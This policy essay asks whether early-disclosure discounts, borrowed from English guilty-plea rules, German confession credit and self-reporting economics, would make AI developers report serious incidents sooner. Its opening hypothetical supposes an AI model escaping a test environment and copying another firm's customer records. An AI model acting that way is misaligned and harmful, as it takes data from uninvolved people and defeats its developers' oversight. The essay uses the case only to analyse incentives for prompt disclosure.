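# Discounts for early disclosure: would a rule borrowed from guilty pleas make AI developers report incidents sooner?

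## Plea discounts, self-reports and the choice of when to report

An early-disclosure discount reduces a penalty more the sooner the offender admits or reports what happened. Criminal courts already use such discounts. In England and Wales, a defendant who pleads guilty at the first hearing normally gets a third off the sentence, but one who waits until the first day of the trial gets at most a tenth off. German courts also give credit for a confession, but have no fixed scale. A similar rule could give companies that develop artificial intelligence a smaller penalty the sooner they told a regulator about a serious incident (an event that caused, or came close to causing, grave harm or loss of control).

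Suppose that engineers at an AI developer check their logs on a Monday and find that one of their models broke out of a test environment over the weekend and copied customer records from another firm's servers. The other firm has not noticed. The developer can call the regulator that day. It can also wait two weeks while it works out what the model copied, has lawyers review the wording and closes a funding round before the news gets out. Or it can fix the fault and keep quiet. Until it reports, the other firm does not know that it needs to protect itself, and other developers may be running models with the same weakness. The proposal assumes that offering a bigger discount for reporting on Monday than for reporting two weeks later would change what the developer does.

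Discovery, here Monday morning, is when the firm itself learns of the incident. Outside detection is when a regulator, victim, journalist or whistleblower learns of it without the firm's report. A self-report is a firm's report to an authority about its own incident or breach. In criminal law, a guilty plea is a formal admission in court that, in England, replaces the trial. A confession is an admission of facts that, in Germany, is evidence the court must still check. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *Legal regulation of plea bargaining is constitutional* (2013) that a bargain over the sentence can never be the sole basis of a German judgment, and that judges must verify any confession resulting from it.

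### Paying for a shorter process, paying for information

By the time a defendant can plead guilty, the police have found a suspect and prosecutors have brought a charge. The plea gives the court a quicker end to the case. The Sentencing Council's *Reduction in Sentence for a Guilty Plea* (2017), which English judges follow for companies as well as people, says that a plea normally lessens the crime's impact on victims, spares them and other witnesses from testifying, and saves public time and money on investigations and trials. The Sentencing Academy's *Sentence Reductions for Guilty Pleas* (2025) gives much the same reasons, and adds that judges consider remorse at a different point in sentencing. German courts have had a similar motive. According to the judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court (2013), a confession in a bargained case usually let the judges dispense with further evidence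 and considerably shortened the proceedings.

The English guideline's stated purpose is to encourage defendants who already intend to plead guilty to do so earlier. It forbids anyone to use the discount to pressure a defendant into pleading guilty.

A firm that reports its own incident might otherwise never have been caught. By reporting, it tells the regulator that the incident happened, whom it hurt and what went wrong, perhaps while there is still time to act. Any saving on the investigation is a secondary benefit.

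The state rewards different things in a guilty plea and a self-report, so it should treat evidence differently in each case. English judges must ignore the strength of the evidence when they set the reduction for a plea. That makes sense, since a burglar filmed in the act still spares the householder a day in court by pleading guilty. For self-reports, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, concluded the opposite, that the reduction should be large if the offender comes forward when the police have little evidence and small once they have gathered a lot. A regulator that has already read about an incident in the newspaper learns little from the developer's report of it.

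It is also harder to establish how early a developer reported an incident than how early a defendant pleaded guilty. A court records the date of the first hearing, so nobody can dispute the timing of a plea. But an incident is discovered inside the company. A developer that discovers one on Monday and reports it on Friday has a reason to claim that its engineers understood the logs only on Friday, because it would then get the larger discount.

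### Whether a firm reports

Kaplow and Shavell, who both taught at Harvard Law School, worked out the basic economics using a model in which an authority examines people at random and fines those who have done something harmful. If the fine is £10m and the chance of an examination is 40%, an offender who stays silent can expect to pay £4m on average. A certain fine of £4m is therefore low enough to make reporting worthwhile, and the authority sets the fine for those who report at that amount. Nobody has more reason to offend than before, because the expected cost of offending is still £4m, and the authority no longer has to examine the people who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell proved more generally that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one with it that leads to the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost.

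Their result also holds for accidental harm, as when a firm takes precautions against discharging pollutants and reports the discharges that happen anyway. That is close to the position of a developer whose model escapes from a test. They did assume that offenders know what they have done and are risk-neutral, meaning that they regard a certain fine of £4m and a 40% chance of a £10m fine as equivalent. The case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, since they then gain from swapping an uncertain fine for a certain one. It is weaker if an authority has to process a great many reports of minor acts that it would rarely have caught, because the handling costs can cancel out the saving.

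In their basic model the fine is also the only thing an offender loses by owning up. For a company that is seldom true, so a model of the developer's choice needs two more quantities. Let

- F be the base penalty, before any discount;
- d be the discount, as a share of F;
- L be the outside losses, meaning costs of disclosure that the regulator cannot waive, such as lawsuits, other authorities' penalties and lost customers;
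- p be the chance of outside detection if the firm says nothing;
- S be the extra penalty for concealment.

A firm that reports pays the discounted penalty and bears the outside losses, (1 − d)F + L. A firm that keeps quiet pays nothing if its luck holds. If it does not, the firm pays the full penalty, the outside losses and the concealment penalty, so the expected cost of silence is p(F + L + S). Reporting is the cheaper course, or at least no dearer, when

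(1 − d)F + L ≤ p(F + L + S),

and solving for the discount gives

d ≥ (1 − p)(1 + L/F) − pS/F.

The term (1 − p)(1 + L/F) is what the firm gives up by reporting. With probability 1 − p it would have escaped both the penalty and the outside losses, and the discount has to make up for that. The term pS/F is the amount by which the threat of a concealment penalty reduces the discount needed. The firm weighs that penalty by the chance of detection, so an extra £5m counts for only £1m when p is 20%. With no outside losses and no concealment penalty, the condition becomes d ≥ 1 − p, which is the reduction that Kaplow and Shavell give.

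Outside losses change the picture a good deal. With F at £10m and S at £5m, the smallest discount that makes reporting worthwhile is:

| Chance of outside detection (p) | L = 0 | L = £5m | L = £20m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 110% | 230% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% | 160% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A figure above 100% means that waiving the whole penalty would not be enough. At a 20% chance of detection and £5m of outside losses, the regulator would have to waive the £10m penalty and pay the developer £1m. Waiving the whole penalty is enough only if p is at least L/(F + L + S), which is 25% when outside losses are £5m and 57% when they are £20m. A discount can offer nothing where the law sets no penalty for an incident, and a larger base penalty gives the regulator more to waive. With L at £20m and p at 40%, raising F from £10m to £50m lowers the necessary discount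 from 160% to 80%.

In the model, L is the same whether the firm reports the incident or an outsider exposes it. If customers and juries punish a cover-up more harshly than the incident, the extra punishment works like a concealment penalty and belongs in S.

Firms also differ in p, and each knows its own circumstances better than the regulator does. With £5m of outside losses and the other figures as in the table, a 50% discount persuades only firms that put their chance of detection at 50% or more. Firms therefore report the incidents most likely to have been discovered anyway, and the best-hidden ones stay hidden. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason why real offenders keep quiet. They also suggest that some underestimate the risk or the penalty, that some do not realise a rule covers what they did (a factory might handle a chemical without knowing that the law treats it as toxic),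 and that the reductions on offer are often too small.

Too large a discount weakens deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, deterrence stays the same because the reporter pays exactly what silence would have cost on average. With the same £10m fine and 40% chance of being caught, a 60% discount leaves the offender facing £4m. An 80% discount leaves £2m, and a company that expects an incident to cost it half as much has less reason to spend money on preventing one. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, show that where deterrence is already weak and harmful conduct is profitable, cutting penalties for firms that self-report can increase the total harm, because it makes the misconduct more profitable.

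A heavier penalty for silence avoids part of this problem because it makes reporting more attractive without lowering what a reporter pays. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, showed that under self-reporting a government can raise the penalty for non-reporters at no cost and then achieve the same deterrence while spending less on enforcement. But the firm still multiplies that penalty by p, so the threat does little where outsiders rarely find out.

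Innes focused mainly on clean-up, modelling harms that someone can still reduce after the event, such as a chemical spill. A firm that hides its violation pays for a clean-up only if the authority catches it, whereas a firm that reports always does the efficient amount of clean-up. Kaplow and Shavell mentioned this benefit only in a footnote. For an AI incident it may be the largest benefit of reporting, because the victim can change stolen passwords and other developers can check their own systems. Its size depends on how early the report arrives.

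### When a firm reports

Suppose a developer has decided to report an incident and is only choosing the day. Let d0 be today's discount and d1 tomorrow's. Let h be the chance that an outsider discovers the incident within the next day, and b the developer's benefit from waiting that day, such as more time to investigate, brief its lawyers or finish a funding round.

Reporting today costs (1 − d0)F + L. If the firm waits, then with probability h somebody else gets there first, and the firm pays F + L + S with no discount. With probability 1 − h it reports tomorrow and pays (1 − d1)F + L. Subtracting today's cost from the expected cost of waiting gives the price of a day's delay, and the firm reports today if that price exceeds the benefit:

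(d0 − d1)F + h(d1F + S) > b.

The term (d0 − d1)F is the money the firm is certain to lose because the discount drops overnight. The term h(d1F + S) is the expected loss from discovery by others, which would make the firm forfeit tomorrow's discount and pay the concealment penalty.

Suppose the base penalty is £10m, the concealment penalty is £5m and the daily chance of detection is 1%. If the discount falls from 50% to 30% overnight, waiting a day costs the firm £2m for certain plus a 1% chance of another £8m, an expected cost of £2.08m. If the discount stays at 50%, the expected cost is 1% of £10m, or £0.1m. The firm's financial incentive to report today is therefore about twenty times larger when the discount is about to fall.

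Outside losses no longer appear in the condition, because a firm that is going to report bears them whichever day it chooses. They strongly affect whether a firm reports, but have very little effect on when. Delaying a £20m loss by one day is worth about £5,500 at 10% annual interest. If the delay also lets the firm close a deal that the news would have prevented, that gain is included in b, which may then be very large.

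If the daily chance of detection stayed at 1%, outsiders would find out within a month in 26% of cases and within a hundred days in 63%. More often, the chance is probably highest in the first days, while the victim may still notice something odd, and falls as the evidence becomes harder to find. After that, only a falling discount gives the firm a reason to report quickly.

Some evidence from cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices, suggests that companies respond to changes in this risk. Cartel members can apply to the European Commission for leniency if they confess. Van Damme and Zhou (2016) studied the timing of applications in cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014. The start of an investigation did not change the rate of applications in the market under investigation, but it raised the rate in separate markets where one of the same companies was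 also colluding. This is consistent with companies taking the investigation as a sign that the Commission would look at their other markets next. However, the sample leaves out every cartel that the Commission never prosecuted.

Whether and when firms report therefore depends on both the size of the discount and how quickly it falls. A flat 50% discount with no time limit might bring in many reports, but it would give the developer in the example an incentive of only £0.1m a day to weigh against the advantages of delay. A discount that fell steeply from 10% to nothing would lead the few firms that were going to report anyway to do so sooner.

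Wang, Sun and de Véricourt (2016), in *Inducing Environmental Disclosures*, also derived a falling scale, but from a more complex model. In it, a hazard strikes a firm at random and only the firm knows. The regulator can pay to inspect or offer a reward for disclosure, either a subsidy or a reduced fine. The policy with the lowest cost to society is a simple cycle in which the regulator inspects on a schedule, lets the reward shrink between inspections, and then sets it high again. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) explains that the reward falls at a rate tied to what the firm gains by delaying. This is consistent with the timing condition. Between scheduled inspections h is close to zero, so the daily drop in the discount has to outweigh b, the gain from a day's delay, on its own. If a day's delay is worth £200,000 to a firm facing a £10m penalty,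 the discount must fall by more than two percentage points a day.

They measure time from the last inspection, a date both sides know, which avoids the problem of firms misdating their own discoveries. This works only if the regulator can inspect and would find the hazard if it did. The model also deals with random events beyond the firm's control, such as equipment failures. If carelessness made the incident more likely, the concern Admati and colleagues raise about generous discounts applies again.

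A real scale would probably have steps, because lawyers and judges find steps easier to apply than a curve. Suppose the discount is 50% for the first fourteen days after discovery and 30% from the fifteenth. Waiting another day costs the developer £0.1m on each of the first thirteen days and £2.08m on the fourteenth. Any firm that gains more than £0.1m but less than £2.08m from each day's delay will report on the fourteenth day, so reports bunch just before each deadline. Kim (2015), in *Time to Come Clean?*, found that firms similarly time their disclosures around inspections to pre-empt the penalty, and concluded that surprise inspections are not always better than scheduled ones.

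Smoothing the scale stops reports from bunching, but it makes some firms report later. If the same twenty points are spread over twenty days, one point a day, each day's delay costs a firm about £0.2m. A firm that gains £150,000 a day by waiting now reports on the day of discovery, whereas under the steps it would have waited the full fortnight. But a firm that gains £500,000 a day waits through all twenty days, whereas the single large drop would have led it to report on day fourteen.

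## England and Wales: a fixed scale for guilty pleas

English judges gave shorter sentences for guilty pleas long before there was a written scale for the reductions. According to the Sentencing Academy, a royal commission reported in 1993 that the usual discount was 25% to 30%, and agreed with the Court of Appeal that an earlier plea should earn a larger one. Parliament put the practice into statute a year later. Under the current provision, section 73 of the Sentencing Act 2020, a court must take into account the stage at which the offender indicated a guilty plea and the circumstances in which they did so. The Sentencing Council's 2017 guideline, rather than the Act, sets the percentages, and judges must follow it unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

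### From a third to nothing

The judge first decides what sentence the offender would receive after a trial, then works out the reduction, states it in court and subtracts it. A defendant who indicates a guilty plea at the first hearing, normally in a magistrates' court, gets a third off. After that hearing the maximum reduction is a quarter, and it falls as the trial approaches, to a tenth on the first day. A defendant who pleads guilty partway through the trial may get no reduction.

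An offender who would receive 72 months in prison after a trial receives 48 months if they plead guilty at the first hearing. Pleading guilty at the next hearing, in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, reduces the sentence to 54 months, and doing so on the first day of the trial reduces it to 64.8 months. Waiting until the second hearing to plead guilty therefore adds six months to the sentence, and waiting from then until the trial adds another 10.8.

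The longer a defendant waits for trial, the less each month of delay in pleading guilty adds to the sentence, because judges measure lateness by the progress of the case and not by the calendar. The first Crown Court hearing should take place within five weeks of the magistrates sending the case there, so the defendant soon loses the first six months of the discount, and loses the other 10.8 months gradually over the whole wait for trial. If that wait is a year, each month of delay adds about 0.9 months to the sentence. If it is three years, each month adds only 0.3. A scale for AI incidents that counted days from discovery would not vary with a backlog.

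The discount falls over time because a later plea saves less. A defendant who pleads guilty on the morning of the trial still spares the witnesses from testifying, but they have already spent months expecting to testify. The lawyers have prepared the case, and the court has set aside a courtroom that it often cannot fill at such short notice. Lawyers call a trial "cracked" when it ends on the day because the defendant pleads guilty or the prosecution drops the case.

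The same fractions apply to fines, and some regulators have copied the idea for their own penalties. A judge can also give the reduction by changing the type of sentence, for example from prison to a community sentence. For a defendant near the borderline between the two, the plea may be worth far more than a one-third reduction.

As an exception, defendants who could not reasonably have pleaded guilty sooner still get the full one-third discount. This covers someone who needed legal advice or had to see the evidence to understand whether they were guilty, but not someone who knew they were guilty and waited to see how strong the prosecution's case was. A rule for AI developers would similarly need to distinguish the time engineers take to establish what a model did from the time executives take to judge whether the incident will be discovered.

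The English distinction has proved awkward in practice. In a November 2023 paper for its members, the Sentencing Council discussed a complaint that judges often fail to use the exception when they should. Earlier that year the Senior Presiding Judge, who oversees the running of the courts, had told the Council that some defendants had no lawyer at the first hearing, or one with too little time to advise them. Once they had lost the certainty of a one-third discount, they had little reason to plead guilty before the Crown Court hearing. The Council declined to change the rule, saying that it had deliberately restricted the full discount to the first hearing.

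If a defendant pleads guilty but disputes the prosecution's version of events, and the judge hears evidence and rejects the defendant's version, the reduction for pleading guilty is normally halved. A plea at the first hearing then reduces the 72-month sentence to 60 months instead of 48.

Judges must now ignore the strength of the evidence when they set the discount. Until 2017, under a guideline from 2007, they could limit the discount for an immediate plea to 20% if the case was overwhelming. The Sentencing Academy points out that this gave a defendant caught in the act less reason to plead guilty.

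### No place on the scale for telling the police

Admissions in a police interview and co-operation with the investigation do not count towards the plea discount. Judges consider both as mitigation before they apply the scale.

Suppose one accountant confesses to the police about a theft nobody had noticed, and detectives catch another after a year's work. If both plead guilty at the first hearing, both get a third off their sentences. The first should also get a reduction for confessing, but the guideline sets no percentage or deadline for it. One judge might lower the starting sentence from 72 months to 60 for the confession, and the plea would then reduce it to 40. Another might lower it only to 66, which the plea would reduce to 44.

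The Court of Appeal has applied the same separation to groups of offenders. In *Hoddinott* (2019) it confirmed that a conspirator who was the first to plead guilty, and so encouraged the others to follow, could get a reduction of no more than a third for the plea. Any further credit had to come through mitigation.

A developer's report to a regulator resembles the accountant's confession, which the English scale does not cover. The scale can still show whether people act sooner when they face a discount that shrinks over time.

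### The evidence on earlier pleas

The 2017 guideline offers a partial test, because it reduced the discount for some defendants who waited. Under the 2007 version, a defendant could earn the full third by pleading guilty at the first reasonable opportunity, which for the most serious offences might come in the Crown Court. From June 2017, nearly everyone had to indicate a guilty plea at the first hearing to earn it. In the 72-month example, a defendant who waited for the Crown Court might previously have received the full third off, but would now receive a sentence six months longer.

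Before the change, the Sentencing Council's forecasters thought defendants might either plead guilty earlier or carry on as before and serve longer sentences, which could eventually require up to 1,500 more prison places a year. In a later assessment, the Council found that neither had happened.

For the Crown Court it compared June 2016 to May 2017 with the calendar year 2018, leaving a gap so that cases begun under the old guideline could finish. The figures came from Ministry of Justice court statistics:

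| Crown Court | 2014 | Year before the guideline | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea before the trial | 72% | 63% | 59% |
| Cracked trial | 24% | 32% | 35% |

Early pleas were falling before the guideline and continued to fall afterwards. The average number of hearings per case stayed at about 3.3. For offences that either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can try, the average prison sentence for people who pleaded guilty in the Crown Court remained one year and ten months. For the most serious offences, the average rose by two months, but it rose by as much for people convicted after a trial, whom the guideline could not have affected.

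Roberts and Pina-Sanchez (2021), in *Sentence Reductions for a Guilty Plea*, reached a similar conclusion from the ministry's data. They found that 70% of guilty pleas came before the trial in 2014, 58% in 2018 and 61% in 2019. The cracked trial rate averaged 34.5% over the eleven quarters before the change and 34.3% over the eleven quarters after it. The Sentencing Academy's more recent table shows higher levels of early pleading, but also no jump in 2017. The share was 80% in 2016 and 79% in both 2017 and 2018.

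This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may look, because the Council had no comparison group and the courts were changing in other ways at the same time. New case-management schemes had begun, some courts had closed, legal aid rules had changed, and some defence lawyers were struggling to get witness statements and CCTV footage from the prosecution. Any of these could have hidden an effect of the guideline, and the Council said it was difficult to reach a definitive conclusion.

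The available statistics also limited what the Council could measure. The guideline mainly increased how much of the discount defendants lost by not pleading guilty at the first hearing, in the magistrates' court, but no statistics exist on the stage at which defendants plead there. The Crown Court figures separate pleas before the trial from pleas on the day. If the new rule persuaded some defendants to plead guilty in the magistrates' court instead of at their first Crown Court hearing, many of them would no longer have appeared in the Crown Court's trial figures. The remaining defendants would then have seemed to plead later than before.

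If defendants pleaded no earlier and the guideline was stricter about late pleas, sentences should have become longer, but they apparently did not. The assessment included 60 transcripts of judges' sentencing remarks and about 1,700 forms from magistrates' courts, and in most of these cases the reduction matched the guideline. Members of the Council's monitoring group suggested that judges were allowing more for mitigation before they applied the discount. The exception for defendants who needed information may also have restored the full third in some cases. If so, defendants lost less by waiting than the guideline's scale suggested, and had less reason to plead early.

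### The chance of conviction

In June 2018 the Council's researchers also interviewed defendants, but only 26 of them, at two courts in the Midlands: seven in a Crown Court and 19 in a magistrates' court. Most knew about the discount. Those who had pleaded guilty typically said they accepted responsibility, expected to lose or were following their lawyer's advice, and only some in the magistrates' court mentioned a shorter sentence or lower costs. The researchers concluded that the defendants would have pleaded at the same stage anyway.

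An earlier study, which the polling firm Ipsos MORI carried out for the Council in 2011, included only 15 offenders. They cared most about how likely they were to be found guilty. They preferred to weigh up the evidence before deciding how to plead, and the discount began to influence them only once they thought conviction was likely. But they also said that without any reduction there would be little incentive to admit guilt.

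Lawyers gave a different answer in a 2017 survey by Rebecca Helm and colleagues, which the Sentencing Academy cites. The 90 legal practitioners surveyed named sentence reductions more often than anything else as an important consideration for defendants who plead guilty. The two findings are compatible because the value of a discount depends on the chance of conviction. In the basic reporting model from the previous section, a discount d is worth taking when d ≥ 1 − p. If p now stands for the chance of conviction, a third off is worth taking when that chance is at least 67%, a quarter off when it is at least 75%, and a tenth off when it is at least 90%.

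Suppose the defendant facing 72 months puts the chance of conviction at 60% at the first hearing. Going to trial then means 43.2 months on average, which is better than the certain 48 months for pleading guilty at that hearing. Months later the prosecution hands over CCTV footage, and the chance of conviction rises to 95%. A trial now means 68.4 months on average, so the defendant pleads guilty on its first day and gets 64.8 months. The defendant pleaded when the discount was smallest because the footage arrived late. A larger discount at the first hearing would have made an early plea worthwhile only if it had been at least 40%.

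### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales changed its discounts and the flow of information at the same time. Since April 2018, statute has given a defendant charged with a serious offence 25% off for pleading guilty while the case is still in the Local Court, 10% for a plea at least fourteen days before the trial, and 5% after that. A 72-month sentence becomes 54, 64.8 or 68.4 months, so missing the first stage adds 10.8 months, compared with six in England.

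According to Klauzner and Yeong's *The Effect of the Early Appropriate Guilty Plea Reforms on Guilty Pleas*, the discounts came with other changes. Prosecutors had to certify the charges early, the two sides had to negotiate sooner, and defendants were meant to keep the same lawyer throughout.

The state's crime statistics bureau, BOCSAR (2021), measured the results by comparing cases before and after the reform. The earlier group was charged after 13 June 2016 and their cases finished before the reform began, while the later group was charged from 30 April 2018 and their cases finished before 16 March 2020. The analysis adjusted for the type of offence, the defendant's background and criminal record, the time of year and differences between courts and magistrates. This analysis was more careful than the English comparison of yearly percentages, but it had no group of similar defendants outside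 the reform.

Early pleas rose, and the District Court, which hears most serious trials, finished at least seven more cases a week, according to The Canberra Times' *Early guilty pleas rise but delays remain*. But cases were no quicker overall, because longer proceedings in the Local Court, where the lawyers now negotiated, offset the time saved in the District Court.

In a companion study, BOCSAR (2021) interviewed 35 people involved in running the reform, including police, prosecutors and lawyers. More than two thirds said that charges were still being certified late and evidence was still being delivered late.

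The New South Wales result is more encouraging than the English one, but nobody can say how much the discount contributed to it. Defendants there had more to lose by waiting, but they were also supposed to learn the case against them sooner. The difference between the two places is consistent with the idea that a falling discount works best on people who already have the information they need to decide.

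### The proposal for 40%

In July 2025 the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts, led by the former senior judge Sir Brian Leveson, recommended a larger discount for guilty pleas. The Crown Court then had a backlog of more than 75,000 cases, twice as many as in 2019, and was listing some trials for 2029.

Guilty pleas also came later after 2020. Among defendants who pleaded guilty in the Crown Court, the share who did so at the first hearing there rose from 37% in early 2016 to 46% in early 2020, then fell to 34% by the end of 2024. The rise is another reason to be cautious about the finding that the 2017 guideline had no effect, though new case-management schemes could equally explain the rise. The fall is more informative because the scale was the same in 2024 as in 2020, so something else must have changed defendants' behaviour.

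Leveson blamed the delays themselves. The longer a case waits, the more likely it is that a victim withdraws, a witness drops out or prosecutors decide that the case is no longer worth pursuing. For a defendant who is sure to be convicted if the trial goes ahead and plans to plead guilty that morning, waiting from the first Crown Court hearing raises the sentence from 54 months to 64.8. Waiting shortens the expected sentence only if the chance of the case collapsing is above one in six. In 2024, 31% of listed Crown Court trials cracked, but about two thirds of those were late guilty pleas, so only around 11% of listed trials cracked for other reasons. At least on those figures, which leave out cases that prosecutors drop before the day of the trial, waiting is a poor gamble for the average defendant, though it may be a very good one for a defendant whose main accuser is wavering.

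Some defendants have other reasons to wait. Prisoners awaiting trial live under a more relaxed regime than convicted ones, and their time in custody counts towards any sentence. Defence solicitors on legal aid earn more from a cracked trial than from an early plea. Leveson had heard only anecdotal evidence that this affected their advice, but supported a government plan to fix the basic fees for a guilty plea, a cracked trial and a full trial in the ratio 65:75:100, which would still pay 15% more for a cracked trial than for a guilty plea.

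Leveson proposed cutting sentences by 40% for a plea at the first opportunity and by a third for one at the first Crown Court hearing. After that, the judge would decide the discount based on factors such as the stage of the case, the benefit to victims and the public money saved. Leveson deliberately left this vague because he wanted defendants to be certain of the early discount but not of the later ones.

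For the 72-month sentence, the new scale would give 43.2 months at the first hearing and 48 at the second. Pleading early would become more attractive relative to a trial, but the gap between the two hearings would shrink from six months to 4.8, so a defendant who had already decided to plead guilty would have slightly less reason to do so at the first hearing. Much would also depend on the discounts judges gave later in the case. Leveson thought a tenth was too little for someone whose plea on the first day saves the public a nine-month trial, and wanted judges to be able to give more, which would reward the defendants who had waited longest.

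In 2010 Kenneth Clarke, then justice secretary, proposed raising the maximum discount to 50%, but dropped the plan after critics objected that sentences would be too short and that innocent people might plead guilty. In the Council's 2011 research, 58% of those surveyed opposed discounts above a third and 22% supported them.

The government has so far not adopted the 40% proposal. Leveson gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on 11 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, 2025). Three weeks later Lammy (2025), as Lord Chancellor, announced the measures the government would put into law, including fewer jury trials and longer sentencing powers for magistrates. The larger discount was not among them, but the government said it would continue to consider the review's broader recommendations. Senior judges responded in July 2026 (Judiciary of England and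 Wales, *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, 2026), but they left policy questions to ministers and Parliament and did not address the 40% discount.

The Sentencing Council could raise the maximum reduction by changing its own guideline. It seems to have little enthusiasm for doing so, since its staff wrote in its 2023 paper that they had no evidence that the size of the reduction strongly influences the decision to plead guilty.

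### Pressure on innocent defendants

When the Council was drafting the 2017 guideline, The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law, objected that taking a third off for a guilty plea also penalises defendants who go to trial and lose. In the running example, a defendant who pleads guilty at once gets 48 months and one convicted after a trial gets 72, which is a 50% longer sentence for exercising the right to a trial.

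Pleading guilty can shorten the expected sentence for an innocent defendant as well as a guilty one. If the evidence makes conviction 70% likely, the expected sentence is 50.4 months at trial and 48 months with a guilty plea. Raising the discount to 40% would give either defendant a shorter expected sentence from pleading guilty once the chance of conviction exceeded 60%, down from 67%.

The pressure to plead guilty is heaviest when a plea may let someone held in jail before trial go home, or let someone on the borderline of a prison sentence avoid prison altogether. The Sentencing Academy also describes research on defendants with learning difficulties, autism or mental illness, who may not understand the charge or know that they have a defence. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Beware the new early guilty plea sentencing guidelines* adds that the first hearing comes too soon for a lawyer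 to assess the evidence properly.

Guilty defendants who hold out because they distrust the system serve longer for the same crime. In the Council's figures for 2017, 90% of white offenders sentenced in the Crown Court had pleaded guilty, compared with 82% of black offenders. In a 2017 review of the treatment of ethnic minorities, Lammy argued that many ethnic minority defendants did not trust their state-funded solicitors or believe that an early admission would bring a lighter sentence.

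Defenders of the discount reply that it is modest and that defendants have lawyers. In the Sentencing Academy's example, an offender sentenced to eight months would serve four in prison. A quarter off for a guilty plea reduces that to three, and one month may not be enough to make an innocent person give up a defence. The campaign group Fair Trials, which criticises the much larger and less predictable discounts in the United States, praised the English guideline for capping the discount at a third and applying it openly to nearly everyone. The 1993 royal commission saw no serious objection to such inducements, provided that the defendant was guilty and had competent advice. But the concern is about innocent defendants, whom the first condition excludes, and some defendants in the magistrates' courts have no lawyer.

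Defenders can also point out that 88% of offenders sentenced in the Crown Court had pleaded guilty, both before and after the 2017 guideline. But the guideline left the maximum discount at a third, so the figures are weak evidence of how a 40% maximum would affect pleas. Some of those who pleaded guilty could also have been innocent, even though the share stayed the same.

Leveson accepted that a larger discount might increase the risk. The review proposed researching how judges can check that a plea is voluntary and publishing statistics on how courts use the reduction. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025) found it unclear how these measures would reduce the pressure on defendants in practice. Judges have already rejected another of Leveson's ideas, that they routinely indicate the sentence that would follow a guilty plea. They said the risk of defendants feeling undue pressure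 outweighed the likely benefit.

If defendants mostly ignore the size of the discount, a 40% discount will put little pressure on innocent people to plead guilty, but it will not bring many pleas forward either. If defendants do respond to it, some of them may be innocent. A company that reports an incident too readily is in a less serious position than a person imprisoned for something they did not do, although over-reporting also causes problems.

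## Germany: credit for confessing, with cut-off dates

German law has no guilty plea, so a full confession on the first day does not end the trial. Weigend and Turner, in *The Constitutionality of Negotiated Criminal Judgments in Germany*, trace this to two principles. Judges must investigate the facts themselves, whatever the prosecution and defence agree, and the sentence must match the offender's blameworthiness. Germany has nothing like the English scale because a judge who shortened a sentence merely to save court time would breach the second principle.

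Even so, most German cases end without a full trial. In 2012 prosecutors dealt with about 4.5 million cases that had a known suspect, and dropped 77% of them. In just over half of the rest, they asked a judge for a penal order, a written judgment that can impose a fine or a suspended prison sentence of up to a year. The order does not require a confession, and the defendant gets a trial only by objecting to it.

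### What a confession is worth

Section 46 of the Criminal Code requires judges to weigh everything for and against the offender, including their behaviour after the offence. A confession counts, but the section sets no percentage discount or deadline. The details come from the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), the highest criminal court.

The BGH (2019) ruled that the weight of a confession depends on how far the defendant owns up to the offence, shows insight and remorse, and helps to bring the matter to a close. Police in that case had arrested a drug dealer in a courier's car with €27,750 and nine kilograms of marijuana. The trial court gave him credit for a largely complete, early and remorseful confession. Prosecutors appealed, pointing out that he had said nothing about what the rest of the gang did, but the BGH upheld the credit.

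An early confession tends to weigh more partly because it looks more sincere. In January 2023 the BGH (2023) ruled on the case of a defendant who had confessed to an offence at a first trial and stayed silent at a second. The second court gave no credit for the confession. The BGH overturned the sentence for that offence and added that the confession had come so early that it was unlikely to be insincere.

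Judges may also give a confession less weight if the defendant admits only what the evidence has already proved (BGH 2013). The trial court in the 2013 case went too far by giving no credit at all. It reasoned that other evidence could have proved the same facts, but it had also written that its findings rested mainly on the confession.

German judges, unlike English judges, may therefore take the strength of the evidence into account. That is closer to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend for self-reports, but it makes the reward hard to predict. An English defendant facing 72 months knows that waiting until after the first hearing to plead guilty adds six months to the sentence, while a German defendant knows only that a confession will probably be worth less once the witnesses have testified.

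### Bargains over the sentence

Judges and defence lawyers were striking bargains by the 1970s, although no statute provided for them. Complex cases, many involving white-collar crime, were taking more time than the courts had. Parliament regulated the practice in 2009, in section 257c of the Code of Criminal Procedure.

The judges can offer a lower and an upper limit for the sentence, and normally expect a confession in return. If a defendant would get 72 months after a contested trial, for example, they might offer a range of 48 to 54 months. The prosecution and the defendant may comment, and the bargain takes effect once both accept it. The judges cannot agree to convict the defendant of a lesser offence, and they must still establish the facts. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that they must check the confession against evidence presented at the public hearing, and that comparing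 it with the case file is not enough.

The court can withdraw from the bargain if it overlooked an important circumstance, or a new one emerges, and it concludes that the sentencing range no longer fits the offender's guilt. It can also withdraw if the defendant does not act as it expected, for instance by confessing only in part. If the court withdraws, it may not use the confession as evidence. But Weigend and Turner point out that the same judges, who have heard the confession, still try the case, and that the wording of the law does not exclude other evidence the confession led to. The court must warn the defendant of these risks before the defendant accepts the bargain.

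The Constitutional Court's 2013 judgment dealt with four defendants who had confessed under such bargains. A Berlin court had told one of them, who faced two charges of aggravated robbery, that a contested trial could bring at least three years for each, but that a confession could bring a suspended sentence. The defendant had an 85-minute break to decide, then only confirmed the charges. According to Weigend and Turner, the bargain cut the sentence from four years to two and suspended it. The Constitutional Court held that the Berlin judges had not checked the confession properly, and that such a wide gap between the two outcomes put unacceptable pressure on the defendant to confess. It set no maximum discount, saying that nobody could calculate the limit mathematically.

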